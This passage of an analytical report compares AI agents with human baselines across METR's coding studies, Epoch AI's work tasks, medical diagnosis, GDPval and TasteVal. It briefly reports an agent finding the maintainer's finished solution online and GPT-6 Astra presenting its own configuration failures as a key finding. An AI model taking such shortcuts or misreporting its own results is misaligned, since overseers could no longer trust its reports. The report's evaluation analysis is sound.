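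### Converting the horizon into maintainer time

The most obvious explanation is the difference in reference humans. METR's horizons are based on contractors new to the task, while the trial followed developers with years of experience on their projects. On issues from METR's own repository, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and the contractors' times were the better guide to what agents could do. At those ratios, one hour of contractor time equals 3 to 12 minutes of maintainer time (own calculation). If that was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's real horizon in these projects, the trial's two-hour issues were 10 to 36 times that length, and the choice of reference human would fully explain why the results differ.

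The ratios may not apply to the trial, because they come from issues that took maintainers 5 to 20 minutes and most of the trial's issues took much longer. METR soon had data for a more direct test.

### An agent alone on the trial's own issues

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, reports a test of an agent working by itself on 18 issues from two of the trial's repositories. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. The issues had taken their human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours.

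METR chose issues whose human solution came with unit tests, which check whether code behaves as intended, and started with the shortest. It prepared a working copy of each project as it stood before the human fix, so the agent did not have to install anything. The agent was a basic one built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It could search the project, edit files and run commands, but it never saw the maintainers' tests. It also had internet access, and METR discarded several runs in which it found the maintainer's finished solution on GitHub.

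The agent's solutions passed all of the maintainer's tests 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of ±19 percentage points. METR then picked one solution per issue at random and reviewed 15 of them by hand, leaving out three for lack of time. None of the 15 was mergeable, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
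|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in the code's quality | 64% | 50% |

Every solution had at least three of these problems. One issue asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji, which computers often store as several characters. The agent's function worked, but it was longer than the maintainer's, ignored an existing function that counts such characters, and came with inadequate tests, poor documentation and formatting errors. METR thought a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

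The estimated repair time averaged 42 minutes across the 15 solutions. The four that had passed the tests averaged 26 minutes, a third of the time a maintainer took on the average issue. The other eleven therefore averaged about 48 minutes (own calculation). These are rough guesses by people who were not the projects' maintainers and who could see from the finished human solution what the agent's draft was missing. A developer who had only the draft would probably need longer.

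### What the 38% means for the context explanation

If missing context had made these issues far harder for the agent than the maintainers' times suggest, the agent should have passed the tests much less often. We can estimate how much less often with METR's formula. Its slope β is about 0.86 if 80% horizons are about a fifth of 50% horizons, which gives a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes a 44% chance of completing a 78-minute issue.

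That calculation uses the maintainer's time unadjusted. Under the context explanation, it should use the contractor's time, which would be 5 to 18 times as long. The table gives the prediction for each case, and for a newcomer who needs a fixed 80 extra minutes, which is the average in METR's own repository. The last column uses a steeper slope, based on METR's horizons for this model. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites these as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. All the predictions are this report's calculations.

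| Assumed length for a contractor | Predicted success | With the steeper slope |
|---|---|---|
| 78 minutes, the same as the maintainer | 44% | 38% |
| 78 minutes plus 80 | 30% | 19% |
| 5 times as long (6.5 hours) | 17% | 6% |
| 18 times as long (23 hours) | 6% | 1% |

The measured 38% fits the prediction from the maintainer's time and is far above the prediction for a factor of 18. The interval runs from 19% to 57%, which just excludes a factor of 5 and is consistent with factors up to about 4, or about 2 with the steeper slope. METR ran the study to reconcile its two results, and this finding is evidence against the simplest way of doing so.

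METR similarly concludes that writing the core code for these issues was no harder than benchmark tasks of about an hour. But it adds in a footnote that we should expect these issues to be easier than the benchmark's tasks because the times are maintainers' times, which seems backwards. An issue that takes a maintainer 78 minutes would take a contractor longer, so it should be harder than a task that takes a contractor 78 minutes.

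The test covers only eighteen issues, and running the agent repeatedly on each adds little information because repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result. In METR's larger data set, Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated attempts by one model at one task and found that 83% of the sets were all successes or all failures. If the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

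The choice of issues also favoured the agent. Work that comes with many tests tends to be clearly specified, and both projects discuss their work in public and document it well. METR read all 18 issues and judged that none required private knowledge. On one of them, a comment specified where in the code to make the change, which existing feature to imitate and what to call the new test file. The result is good evidence that context is a small obstacle for an agent when a project writes it down, but much weaker evidence about projects that leave it unwritten.

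The 78 minutes also include work that the tests don't check, such as writing tests and documentation and making corrections after review. If that work took 26 minutes, as the repair estimates suggest, the core code took 52, and the predictions become 53% with no multiplier, 22% with a factor of 5 and 9% with a factor of 18 (own calculations). The prediction with a factor of 5 is then just inside the interval.

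Nguyen and Fithian, however, found a flat stretch in success rates between 2 and 30 minutes, so most of the fall from 80% to 50% must happen above 30 minutes. The slope there is steeper than 0.86, and the true predictions for tasks of 6.5 or 23 hours are probably lower than those in the table's middle column.

The two experiments agree if newcomers mainly need a fixed amount of extra time. An extra 80 minutes makes a 5-minute job 17 times as long but only doubles a 78-minute one. Under that assumption, the prediction is 30%, or 19% with the steeper slope, and both are compatible with the measured result. On this reading, context made METR's tiny internal issues look very hard for agents but made the trial's longer issues only moderately harder.

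### Tests and a maintainer's standard

The agent did much worse by the maintainers' standard than on their tests. None of its 15 solutions was mergeable, so the true share of mergeable solutions could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. If METR's formula holds for mergeable work with the same slope, a success rate below 18% on 78-minute issues means a horizon below about 14 minutes (own calculations). Changing the standard would therefore shorten the horizon by a factor of at least four, even though the human times come from the same maintainers. The context explanation requires a reduction of about the same size.

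Each flaw was small, but a change is mergeable only if it has none of them. METR notes that a simple reminder to write documentation might fix one flaw, and that better instructions with good examples from the project might narrow the gap. It also warns that both projects are large and strict, and that agents may do better where standards are looser. The score of zero came from METR's own staff, who are outsiders to the projects. Later studies have had the projects' maintainers review agents' work.

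The randomised trial timed developers' work until a change met the project's standard. Becker and colleagues found that issues done with AI needed 15 minutes of further work after review, compared with 9 minutes for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewers' corrections therefore explain little of the slowdown, and developers seem to have made most of the repairs before submitting their changes.

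Lijo uses an invented example to show that the measured time saving depends on when timing stops. Two analysts get the same AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks it against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, leaving both errors in. A study that only timed them would credit the second analyst with the larger saving, and whoever found the errors later would have to deal with them. Scoring an agent with an automatic test suite has much the same problem, because it leaves out the work of fixing anything the tests fail to check.

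### When a draft saves time

A time horizon describes an agent working alone, and nobody has to finish the tasks it fails. In the trial, a developer had to finish every issue, including those the AI had failed on. The August figures allow a rough estimate of how much time those failures add.

Suppose a developer needs H minutes to do an issue alone. With AI, the developer spends c minutes on prompting, waiting and reviewing. With probability p the draft is good enough to keep and needs R minutes of repair. Otherwise the developer discards it and does the whole job by hand. The expected time is

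c + p·R + (1 − p)·H,

which is less than H only if c is below p·(H − R). For an issue of 78 minutes, a 38% chance of a usable draft and 26 minutes of repair, the limit is 0.38 × 52, or about 20 minutes (own calculation). A developer who spends more than that on prompting, waiting and reviewing would have been faster without AI.

Twenty minutes is not much for an issue that may need several prompts. In the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) gives a reason why experts in particular can exceed twenty minutes. Someone who already knows the solution mostly has to type it in, so explaining it to an AI is additional work. Tasks also depend on each other. If the AI does the first part of a job, the developer must work out what it did before doing the second, and it may be quicker for the developer to do both.

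To produce the trial's 19% slowdown on a 78-minute issue, c would have to be about 35 minutes, or 21 minutes for the 2% slowdown at the low end of the confidence interval (own calculations). In the recordings, developers spent 13% of their time reviewing AI output, cleaning it up and waiting for it, or about 12 minutes of a 93-minute issue. This excludes time spent on prompting and abandoned attempts. The calculation therefore explains why these developers had little to gain from AI better than it explains a slowdown as large as 19%.

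The limit is also sensitive to its inputs. Only 27% of the 15 solutions that METR reviewed had passed the tests, and using that pass rate would lower the limit to 14 minutes. A developer who repaired every draft, taking the estimated average of 42 minutes, would have a limit of 36 minutes (own calculations). But METR's estimates of repair time are probably too low for someone without the finished solution, and developers often abandon a bad draft only after trying to save it.

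A newcomer who is five times slower needs 390 minutes to resolve the same issue alone and 130 minutes to repair a good draft. The limit rises to about 100 minutes (own calculation). The newcomer benefits only if prompting, waiting and reviewing do not also take five times as long. If they do, the percentage gain or loss is the same as the maintainer's.

METR's contractors took 2.3 times as long as maintainers to grade a solution. If a maintainer spends 25 minutes on prompting, waiting and reviewing, and a newcomer spends 2.3 times that, the maintainer's issue takes 7% longer with AI and the newcomer's takes 11% less time. However, a newcomer who is only twice as slow at the work itself, as the fixed 80 minutes would imply, breaks even at 40 minutes of prompting, waiting and reviewing, and so is 12% slower with AI (own calculations). A lack of context therefore turns a loss into a gain only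 when context speeds up doing the work more than checking it. That is likely for small issues and uncertain for those that take a maintainer an hour or more.

Reviewing would matter less if developers could trust the drafts. Becker suggests that AI might need to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers could accept its suggestions with little checking. Lijo derives a threshold from the time it takes to deal with mistakes. If a fault takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with once it has slipped through, checking is worthwhile unless fewer than 0.85% of drafts are faulty. Showing that a model is that reliable would take 352 checked drafts in a row without a fault. Neither threshold comes from the trial, but both require success rates far above the 50% that defines a time horizon.

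### How the explanations rank

The break-even limit lets us compare the explanations on one scale. Each row changes one thing in the 78-minute issue example, and the limits are again this report's own calculations.

| Change to the example | Most time that prompting, waiting and reviewing can take |
|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes |
| Drafts that pass the tests need no repair | 30 minutes |
| The developer is twice as slow at doing and repairing the work | 40 minutes |
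| Every draft passes the tests but needs 26 minutes of repair | 52 minutes |

The first reason is that AI agents are unreliable, and a developer's work has to be finished. A success rate of around 40% is respectable on a benchmark, but it means that on most issues the developer spends time on the AI's attempt and then has to do the job anyway.

The maintainer's standard ranks second. It accounts for only ten minutes in the table, but this understates its effect, because the standard also made developers read the drafts so closely. For an agent working alone it would rank first, since applying it reduced the success rate from 38% to 0 out of 15.

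Context is the third factor, mainly because a developer with five years on a project is already fast without AI, so an AI draft saves them less time. The evidence that missing context made the issues harder for the agent is weaker, at least in these two well-documented projects. If the trial had used contractors, it might well have found a gain on small issues, but the August results give little reason to expect a large gain on long ones.

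It is harder to tell how much differences in tools contribute to the gap. Becker points out that METR puts a lot of effort and computing into getting good results from its agents, while Cursor may have got less out of the same models. However, the August study used a basic agent, which still passed the tests about as often as its horizon predicted. Running Cursor's own agent on the 18 issues would have settled the point, but nobody did. Some developers also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose horizon was only about half an hour. Under the formula, that shorter horizon lowers the chance of success on a 78-minute issue from 44% to 30% (own calculation), which is too small a drop to explain the gap by itself.

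Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR scored its tasks on 16 features such as unclear feedback, limited resources and changing surroundings. Each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted. No task had more than eight of these features, while writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. This penalty could matter a lot for open-ended work, but the agent's test results on the trial's issues show no sign of it.

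Chance could account for much of the slowdown, but not easily for the absence of the large saving that outside experts had expected.

The order of these explanations should change as models improve. An agent with a horizon of one working week would pass the tests on about 95% of 78-minute issues. If its drafts still needed 26 minutes of repair, the limit would rise from 20 minutes to 49, and if they needed none, to 74 (own calculations). METR's follow-up to the trial already points towards a gain, though with acknowledged selection effects. *Vibe Coding* reports that ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less. Once agents pass the tests nearly every time, further time savings will depend mostly on how much work their drafts need before a maintainer will accept them.

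## In-house staff as the standard of quality

In most of the comparisons so far, people supplied a time or a score for agents to beat. In-house staff can also set the standard of quality, by deciding whether they would accept an agent's work from a colleague. But they may reject work because it is poor or because it ignores local habits, which a skilled outsider wouldn't know either.

### Epoch AI's work tasks

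Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests models on jobs its own staff do. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on such jobs. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

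In an earlier round, from October, Epoch scored models' work against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The score is the share of items that the model's work meets, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

That round had 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model received about as much context as a new hire would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help. The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, while models with downloadable weights struggled even with that work.

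A score of 65% is further from acceptable work than it sounds. If a task had ten rubric items and a model met each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten in only 1.3% of attempts. To meet all ten half the time, it would have to meet each item 93% of the time (own calculations). Real faults tend to occur together, so the true figures are probably less extreme. But a model's score could still rise for a long time before Epoch could use its work unrevised, and the work could then become usable quite suddenly.

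This has already happened with one task. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. If it had stayed as a twelfth task with a full score, and all tasks counted equally, the leaders' average would have been about 68% (own calculation). Removing a task that AI can do makes AI more likely to fall short of the standard on the test.

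Some of the faults that Hong and colleagues describe would be faults at any organisation. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A competent researcher should have noticed the mistake. The other example is less clearly a fault by general standards. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, whereas an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. Most designers would probably prefer the second chart, but the Epoch designer also knew the house style from daily work.

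### Maintainers' verdicts on changes that passed the tests

METR repeated its August 2025 review on a larger scale in March 2026, this time with active maintainers as the judges. The four maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 265 changes that had passed the benchmark's tests (own count), written by agents built on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change, and asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had prompted the agents to write any.

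Based on METR's averages, the maintainers would have merged about 39% of these changes. Either poor code from the agents or strict maintainers could explain that rate, so METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written for the same benchmark issues and that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of those.

METR uses this figure as the human baseline and divides the agents' results by it. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of an agent's changes, the agent's adjusted score is 50%. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a change as good enough if a maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

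| Standard | Agents' changes that passed the tests | Human-written changes | Agents' rate as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer would merge it | 39% | 68% | 58% |
| At least 80% of the way there | 59% | About 85% | 69% |

The agents' figures and the last column are this report's own calculations from METR's averages.

The adjustment lowers the share of test-passing changes that maintainers would reject from about 61% to 42%. METR describes the adjusted figure as roughly half. The adjustment is imprecise because it rests on only 47 human-written changes. The 95% confidence interval for their 68% acceptance rate is about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted rejection rate could be anywhere from 27% to 51% even if the agents' own rate were exactly right (own calculations). METR's published intervals leave out this source of error.

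The division is also accurate only if maintainers reject good changes equally often whoever wrote them. They may have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects, and approved them for that reason. That would make the human baseline too high, so the agents would look worse than they are.

The human changes also had the advantage of being finished products. OpenAI points out in a discussion of coding benchmarks that open-source changes often come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The person who wrote the accepted version may have corrected it several times on a maintainer's advice, whereas the agents had one attempt and no feedback. The 68% therefore measures how consistently maintainers approve work that their project has already approved. It is probably higher than the rate for a professional's first draft, and METR warns against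 treating the study as an equal comparison of AI and people.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how models have been exposed to the benchmark in training. This exposure favours the agents, because a model that has seen a project's accepted fix should find it easier to write one the maintainers like. Agents might therefore do worse on new issues.

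The result is still much better for the agents than August's zero out of 15. A likely reason is that the changes were smaller. The human solutions in the March sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the August review, and a short fix gives an agent fewer opportunities to break a project's conventions.

METR also calculated time horizons by both standards, using the benchmark's estimates of how long each fix takes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' verdicts. GPT-5's fell from 39 minutes to 2, and Claude Opus 4's from 35 to 4, so the change of standard reversed the order of those two models. The reversal fits METR's finding that GPT-5 was substantially weaker at code quality than the Anthropic models. These horizons are rough because few of the benchmark's tasks are very short or very long, but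 the drop is large for all three models.

The study is much weaker evidence about progress. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

### Evaluations and arguments judged at METR

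The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR extends this approach to parts of AI research that no test suite can score. In one task, according to Newsroom America, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers rated the designs. The staff considered none of them useful. Yet METR places recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true only if the bar is lower than the standard a design must meet for METR to use it.

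The finding that nothing was useful is clear enough for METR as an employer, but a comparison with professionals needs a baseline of human proposals, equivalent to the 47 human-written changes. Most ideas for new evaluations are probably not worth building, whoever proposes them. If METR's staff found one in ten proposals from outside researchers useful, a set of ten equally good AI proposals would contain no useful ones 35% of the time (own calculation). The improvement over the past year is easier to interpret, if the staff's standards stayed the same.

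In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) lists as one of five tasks in its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5. People may have provided both the human baseline and the answer key. If the correct score for each argument is the one a group of raters gave it, the test measures agreement with those raters.

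An invented example shows how this can distort the comparison. Suppose 60% of the variation in each rater's scores reflects the quality of the arguments, 20% reflects tastes that the whole group shares, and 20% is specific to that rater. The scores of any two members would then have a correlation of 0.80. A model whose scores matched quality perfectly but did not reflect the group's tastes would have a correlation of only 0.77 with either member's scores (own calculations), so it would fall short of human performance even though it measured quality more accurately. The result at METR therefore depends on whether the people who beat the models came from the same group as the raters, and Newsroom America does not identify those people.

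Newsroom America also mentions a similar finding from OpenAI, whose models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original collection. People disagree about how to interpret this gap. It could come from a stricter standard, missing context or harder work, and comparing the two sets of tasks can't separate these causes.

### Better work or a better fit

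An employer has good reason to care whether work fits its conventions. A correct change that ignores a project's conventions makes the code harder to maintain, and a chart in the wrong style needs redoing before publication. But poor fit with one organisation does not show that AI falls short of professionals in general, because an outside professional's work would fit poorly too.

The reasons for rejection help to separate general faults from breaches of house style. METR's maintainers recorded whether a change failed to solve the problem, broke other code or fell short on code quality. The first two are faults in any project. The third covers both general faults, such as needlessly long code, and departures from a project's own rules. All three problems occurred among changes that had passed the tests, so the maintainers were not just enforcing house style. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many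 more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its changes didn't work properly.

The lenient standard, which also counts nearly finished changes, supports the same conclusion. It raised the agents from 58% of the human rate to 69%, which leaves about three quarters of the shortfall (own calculation). If the agents' only problem had been finishing touches to suit a maintainer's taste, the lenient standard should have brought them close to the human rate.

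The maintainers' standards also seem partly local or personal. They would have turned down almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted. Yet they rated the average human change about 90% of the way to mergeable, so they disagreed with earlier reviewers mostly over details. The gap between test scores and adjusted merge rates also varied by project, from 18 percentage points in scikit-learn and 23 in Sphinx to 43 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so one strict person could account for much of the difference between those two.

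Epoch's tests offer only examples on this point. The most detailed come from their forerunner, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), in which the researcher Anson Ho gave agents three kinds of task from Ho's own work and found none of the results good enough to use. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article that left out some of the survey questions it was meant to cover and gave explanations without evidence, faults any editor would object to. Ho also disliked the stiff style and found some terms not explained to Ho's liking. The causes Ho lists include weak data analysis and graphs, and too little context about Ho's writing preferences. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in all, Ho still preferred to rewrite the article from scratch.

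Ho considered it a bit unfair to judge a first draft, since colleagues usually comment on Ho's own drafts. The October test allowed no such feedback. A new hire with one attempt and no help might also miss several items on Epoch's rubric. Epoch could check this by giving outside professionals the same tasks, materials and single attempt, and having the same staff grade the results without knowing who did the work. If the outsiders scored 95%, the models' 65% would mostly reflect worse work, but if they scored 70%, it would mostly reflect the difficulty of meeting Epoch's standard from outside.

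Of the three studies, the maintainer study comes closest to separating quality from fit, because the same reviewers also judged human work blind and gave reasons. But its human changes had already been through the projects' own review, so we can't infer from them how an outsider's first attempt would fare. Hong and colleagues compare the models with Epoch's standard and with an Epoch designer, and don't mention any outside professional. METR's rating of evaluation designs, as Newsroom America describes it, doesn't include proposals from outside researchers either.

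METR once graded outsiders and agents in the same way, in its earlier experiment on issues from its own repository. Although the contractors were skilled and had as long as they needed to learn the code, their four solutions averaged 0.75 (own calculation). Four solutions are far too few to set a baseline, but they suggest that an outside professional would also fall short of an in-house standard fairly often.

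## Novices, typical workers and top experts in medicine, office work and research

Outside software, most comparisons include no one like the maintainer, who already knows the project. Researchers choose people mainly by general skill, and the level they choose varies widely. In medicine, Microsoft compared its diagnostic system with the average general physician. For office work, OpenAI used professionals with many years in their occupations. For research, Jaffe and Sherburn kept only the best attempts by specialists.

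### General physicians and rare diseases

MAI-DxO is a Microsoft system that guides a language model through a diagnosis. The model plays five roles, including one that tracks the most likely diseases, one that looks for evidence against them and one that rejects expensive tests of little value. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The journal selects such cases because they are difficult and instructive.

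Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI system then asks questions and orders tests, and a separate language model releases findings only on request. If the published case lacks a test, that model makes up a plausible result so that the missing data doesn't hint at the diagnosis. The participant has one chance to name the disease. Another model grades the answer from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis.

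The 21 physicians compared with the AI system MAI-DxO practised in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They were not allowed to look anything up, partly because a search could have led them to the published case. They diagnosed 19.9% of cases correctly on average, and the best of them diagnosed 41%. MAI-DxO, using OpenAI's o3 as its model, diagnosed 79.9% correctly on a limited testing budget and 85.5% when it combined several runs.

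The simulated team of doctors explains little of this lead, because o3 reached 78.6% with a simple prompt. However, o3 spent $7,850 per case on tests, compared with $2,396 for MAI-DxO on its limited budget and $2,963 for the physicians.

The physicians had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as they could, and they spent only 11.8 minutes on each. Those who spent more on tests tended to be right more often, so a slower pace might have raised their average accuracy. The best physician's score of 41% probably overstates that physician's skill. Each physician attempted about 36 cases, and if all 21 had been equally good, the best score would still have been about 32% by chance (own calculation).

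In October 2026 the journal Science published a new version of the study, in which physicians could use reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that their accuracy on the very hard cases was 36%, against 83% for MAI-DxO. Physicians without textbooks or internet search scored 22%, according to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). That is close to the 19.9% from 2025, so the two versions of the hard test seem comparable for physicians. Reference materials closed 14 points, or about 23%, of the 61-point gap between physicians without these resources and MAI-DxO (own calculation).

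The system changed more than the physicians' results did. In the Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, Сизов (2026) names GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as the models with the best results and attributes much of the improvement to stronger models rather than to Microsoft's software around them.

The new study also used more typical cases, from patients admitted through US emergency departments. These come from hospital records, and Nori, Daswani and colleagues note in *SDBench* that they are closer in form to discharge summaries. Physicians got 47% of them right and MAI-DxO 80%. Compared with the journal's cases, the physicians scored 11 points higher and the system 3 points lower, so its lead shrank from 47 points to 33 (own calculations). Rare diseases are hard for a generalist who may never have seen one, but a language model's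 training text probably covers most of them.

Another study of emergency diagnosis found a smaller gap. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The model received the patient's profile and history at the start, whereas MAI-DxO had to ask for most of its information. The studies also used different models and different definitions of a correct answer, so the 12-point gap doesn't show that the 33-point gap is too large, only that AI's reported lead over emergency physicians varies widely.

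### What specialists would change

The headline of the Korean report translates as "better than doctors". Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) more exactly calls the reference humans "general physicians". Specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult in a hospital, but neither took part in the study. Nori and colleagues recruited only generalists because the cases span so many fields. They ask in their discussion whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with teams of generalists and specialists.

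Replacing the generalists with specialists might not raise the human score. In an invented example, cases are split equally among ten fields, and a specialist solves 70% of cases in their own field but 30% of the others. If researchers assign cases at random, specialists average 34%, slightly less than the generalists' 36%. If every case goes to the right specialist, they score 70%. If a generalist refers the cases and picks the right field four times out of five, the specialists score 62%, and MAI-DxO's lead falls from 47 percentage points to 21. In this example, most of the improvement in the human score comes from referral, which the study left out.

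Whether that matters depends on where someone would use the system. In a remote clinic with no specialists within reach, the alternative may well be one generalist with a textbook, in which case the 36% is the relevant figure. A large teaching hospital should ask how the system compares with its own teams.

The hard cases are also a poor sample of the cases generalists see. A primary care physician spends much of the day deciding that a patient has nothing serious, but no patient in the 2025 test was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who has none. A system could beat generalists on every case in that test and still order too many biopsies in an ordinary clinic.

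### Experienced professionals in office work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compares models with professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants, nurses and software developers. The occupations come from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or building a financial spreadsheet. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the professional's finished product. The average task took a person about seven hours.

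To score a model, OpenAI gives the model's work and a human professional's work to another professional in the same occupation. Without knowing which is which, this grader decides whether one is better or they are equally good. Because the score records preferences between two pieces of work, a grader can prefer the model's report and still consider it unfit to send to a client. This is one reason why high scores on GDPval are compatible with Epoch AI's finding that no model met its standard for employees.

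The professionals in GDPval had to have at least four years' experience, and they averaged 14. OpenAI also screened them with interviews and a test. The median worker in these occupations has passed no such screening, and many workers are in their first few years. The GDPval professionals also had more context, because they completed tasks they had written themselves. Srivastava and colleagues did not allow this in *AppSci-Bench*. Other professionals reviewed each GDPval task several times before OpenAI used it.

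When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, graders rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

These figures count ties as wins for the model. A model that won 40% of comparisons, tied 20% and lost 40% would score 60%, even though it only matched the professionals. Parity is therefore above 50% and rises with the share of ties.

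A simple model shows how much the professionals' skill matters. It assumes that the quality of work follows a bell curve with the same spread for people and AI, and that there are no ties. The middle row of the table gives OpenAI's results, and the other two rows are this report's calculations for people whose work is one standard deviation worse or better on average.

| Reference human | Claude Opus 4.1 preferred | GPT-5.4 preferred |
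|---|---|---|
| Typical worker, one standard deviation below | 74% | 95% |
| GDPval's professionals | 48% | 83% |
| Top professional, one standard deviation above | 22% | 60% |

Nobody has measured how far the median worker is from GDPval's professionals, so the gap of one standard deviation is only an illustration. But if it is roughly right, Opus 4.1 was already well ahead of typical workers on these tasks when it scored slightly behind professionals in the headline result. The choice of reference human matters less for GPT-5.4, which would be ahead in all three rows.

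The graders also add some noise to the scores. In OpenAI's study, two professionals judging the same pair of products agreed about 71% of the time. Part of each score therefore reflects the grader's taste, and even a much better model would lose some comparisons.

GDPval's tasks also leave out work in which experience matters a lot. Each request specifies what to produce, and the model delivers it in one attempt. Much of a senior accountant's or lawyer's work is finding out what the client needs, noticing that an important document is missing, and revising a draft after criticism. A score of 83% means that graders judged the model's work at least as good as the professional's in 83% of comparisons on well-specified tasks, not that the model can do 83% of the work in those occupations.

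### The best of several researchers

In *TasteVal*, from October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn gave each expert a task in their own research area. The baseline for each task was the best of at least two expert attempts, with an average of three. Claude Opus 5.5 still used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

The best score among several experts is a higher bar than the average expert's score. Suppose half the experts in a field would score 60 on a task and the other half 100, for an average of 80. If two experts are picked at random, the better score is 100 three times out of four and 60 otherwise, which averages 90. With three experts, the best score averages 95. A model that always scores 85 would beat the average expert by 5 points but lose to the better of two experts by an average of 5.

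Comparing models with an average expert instead of the better of two could change which models count as better than experts on *TasteVal*. If experts' efficiency on a task follows a log-normal distribution in which the typical difference from the average is a factor of two, the better of two experts is about 1.5 times as efficient as the average one. The last column of the table shows the published results recalculated against an average expert. The assumed distribution and the recalculated figures are this report's own.

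| Model | Against the expert baseline | Against an average expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 (0.76 to 3.81) | 2.5 (1.1 to 5.6) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 3.4 (1.7 to 6.5) |

Opus 4.8 would move from below human performance to above it. Fable 5.1, which refused one of the eight tasks, would move from a result consistent with a tie to a fairly clear win. With the best of three experts, the columns would differ by a factor of 1.8.

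The dates would change much less. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models on these tasks has doubled every three months, so they would overtake the better of two experts only about seven weeks after overtaking the average one. The choice of expert matters more when progress is slower. Before December 2025, a doubling took 14 months, so the same difference in skill would have amounted to nearly eight months of progress (own calculations).

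The best-of-several rule also affects the cost comparison, because an employer who wants the better of two expert attempts has to pay for both. Two expert attempts cost about 65 times as much as one run of Opus 5.5, and three cost about 97 times as much. For the price of one expert attempt, the employer could buy 32 runs of Opus 5.5 and keep the best (own calculations). Jaffe and Sherburn expect that spending as much on the agents as on the experts could improve the agents' results substantially.

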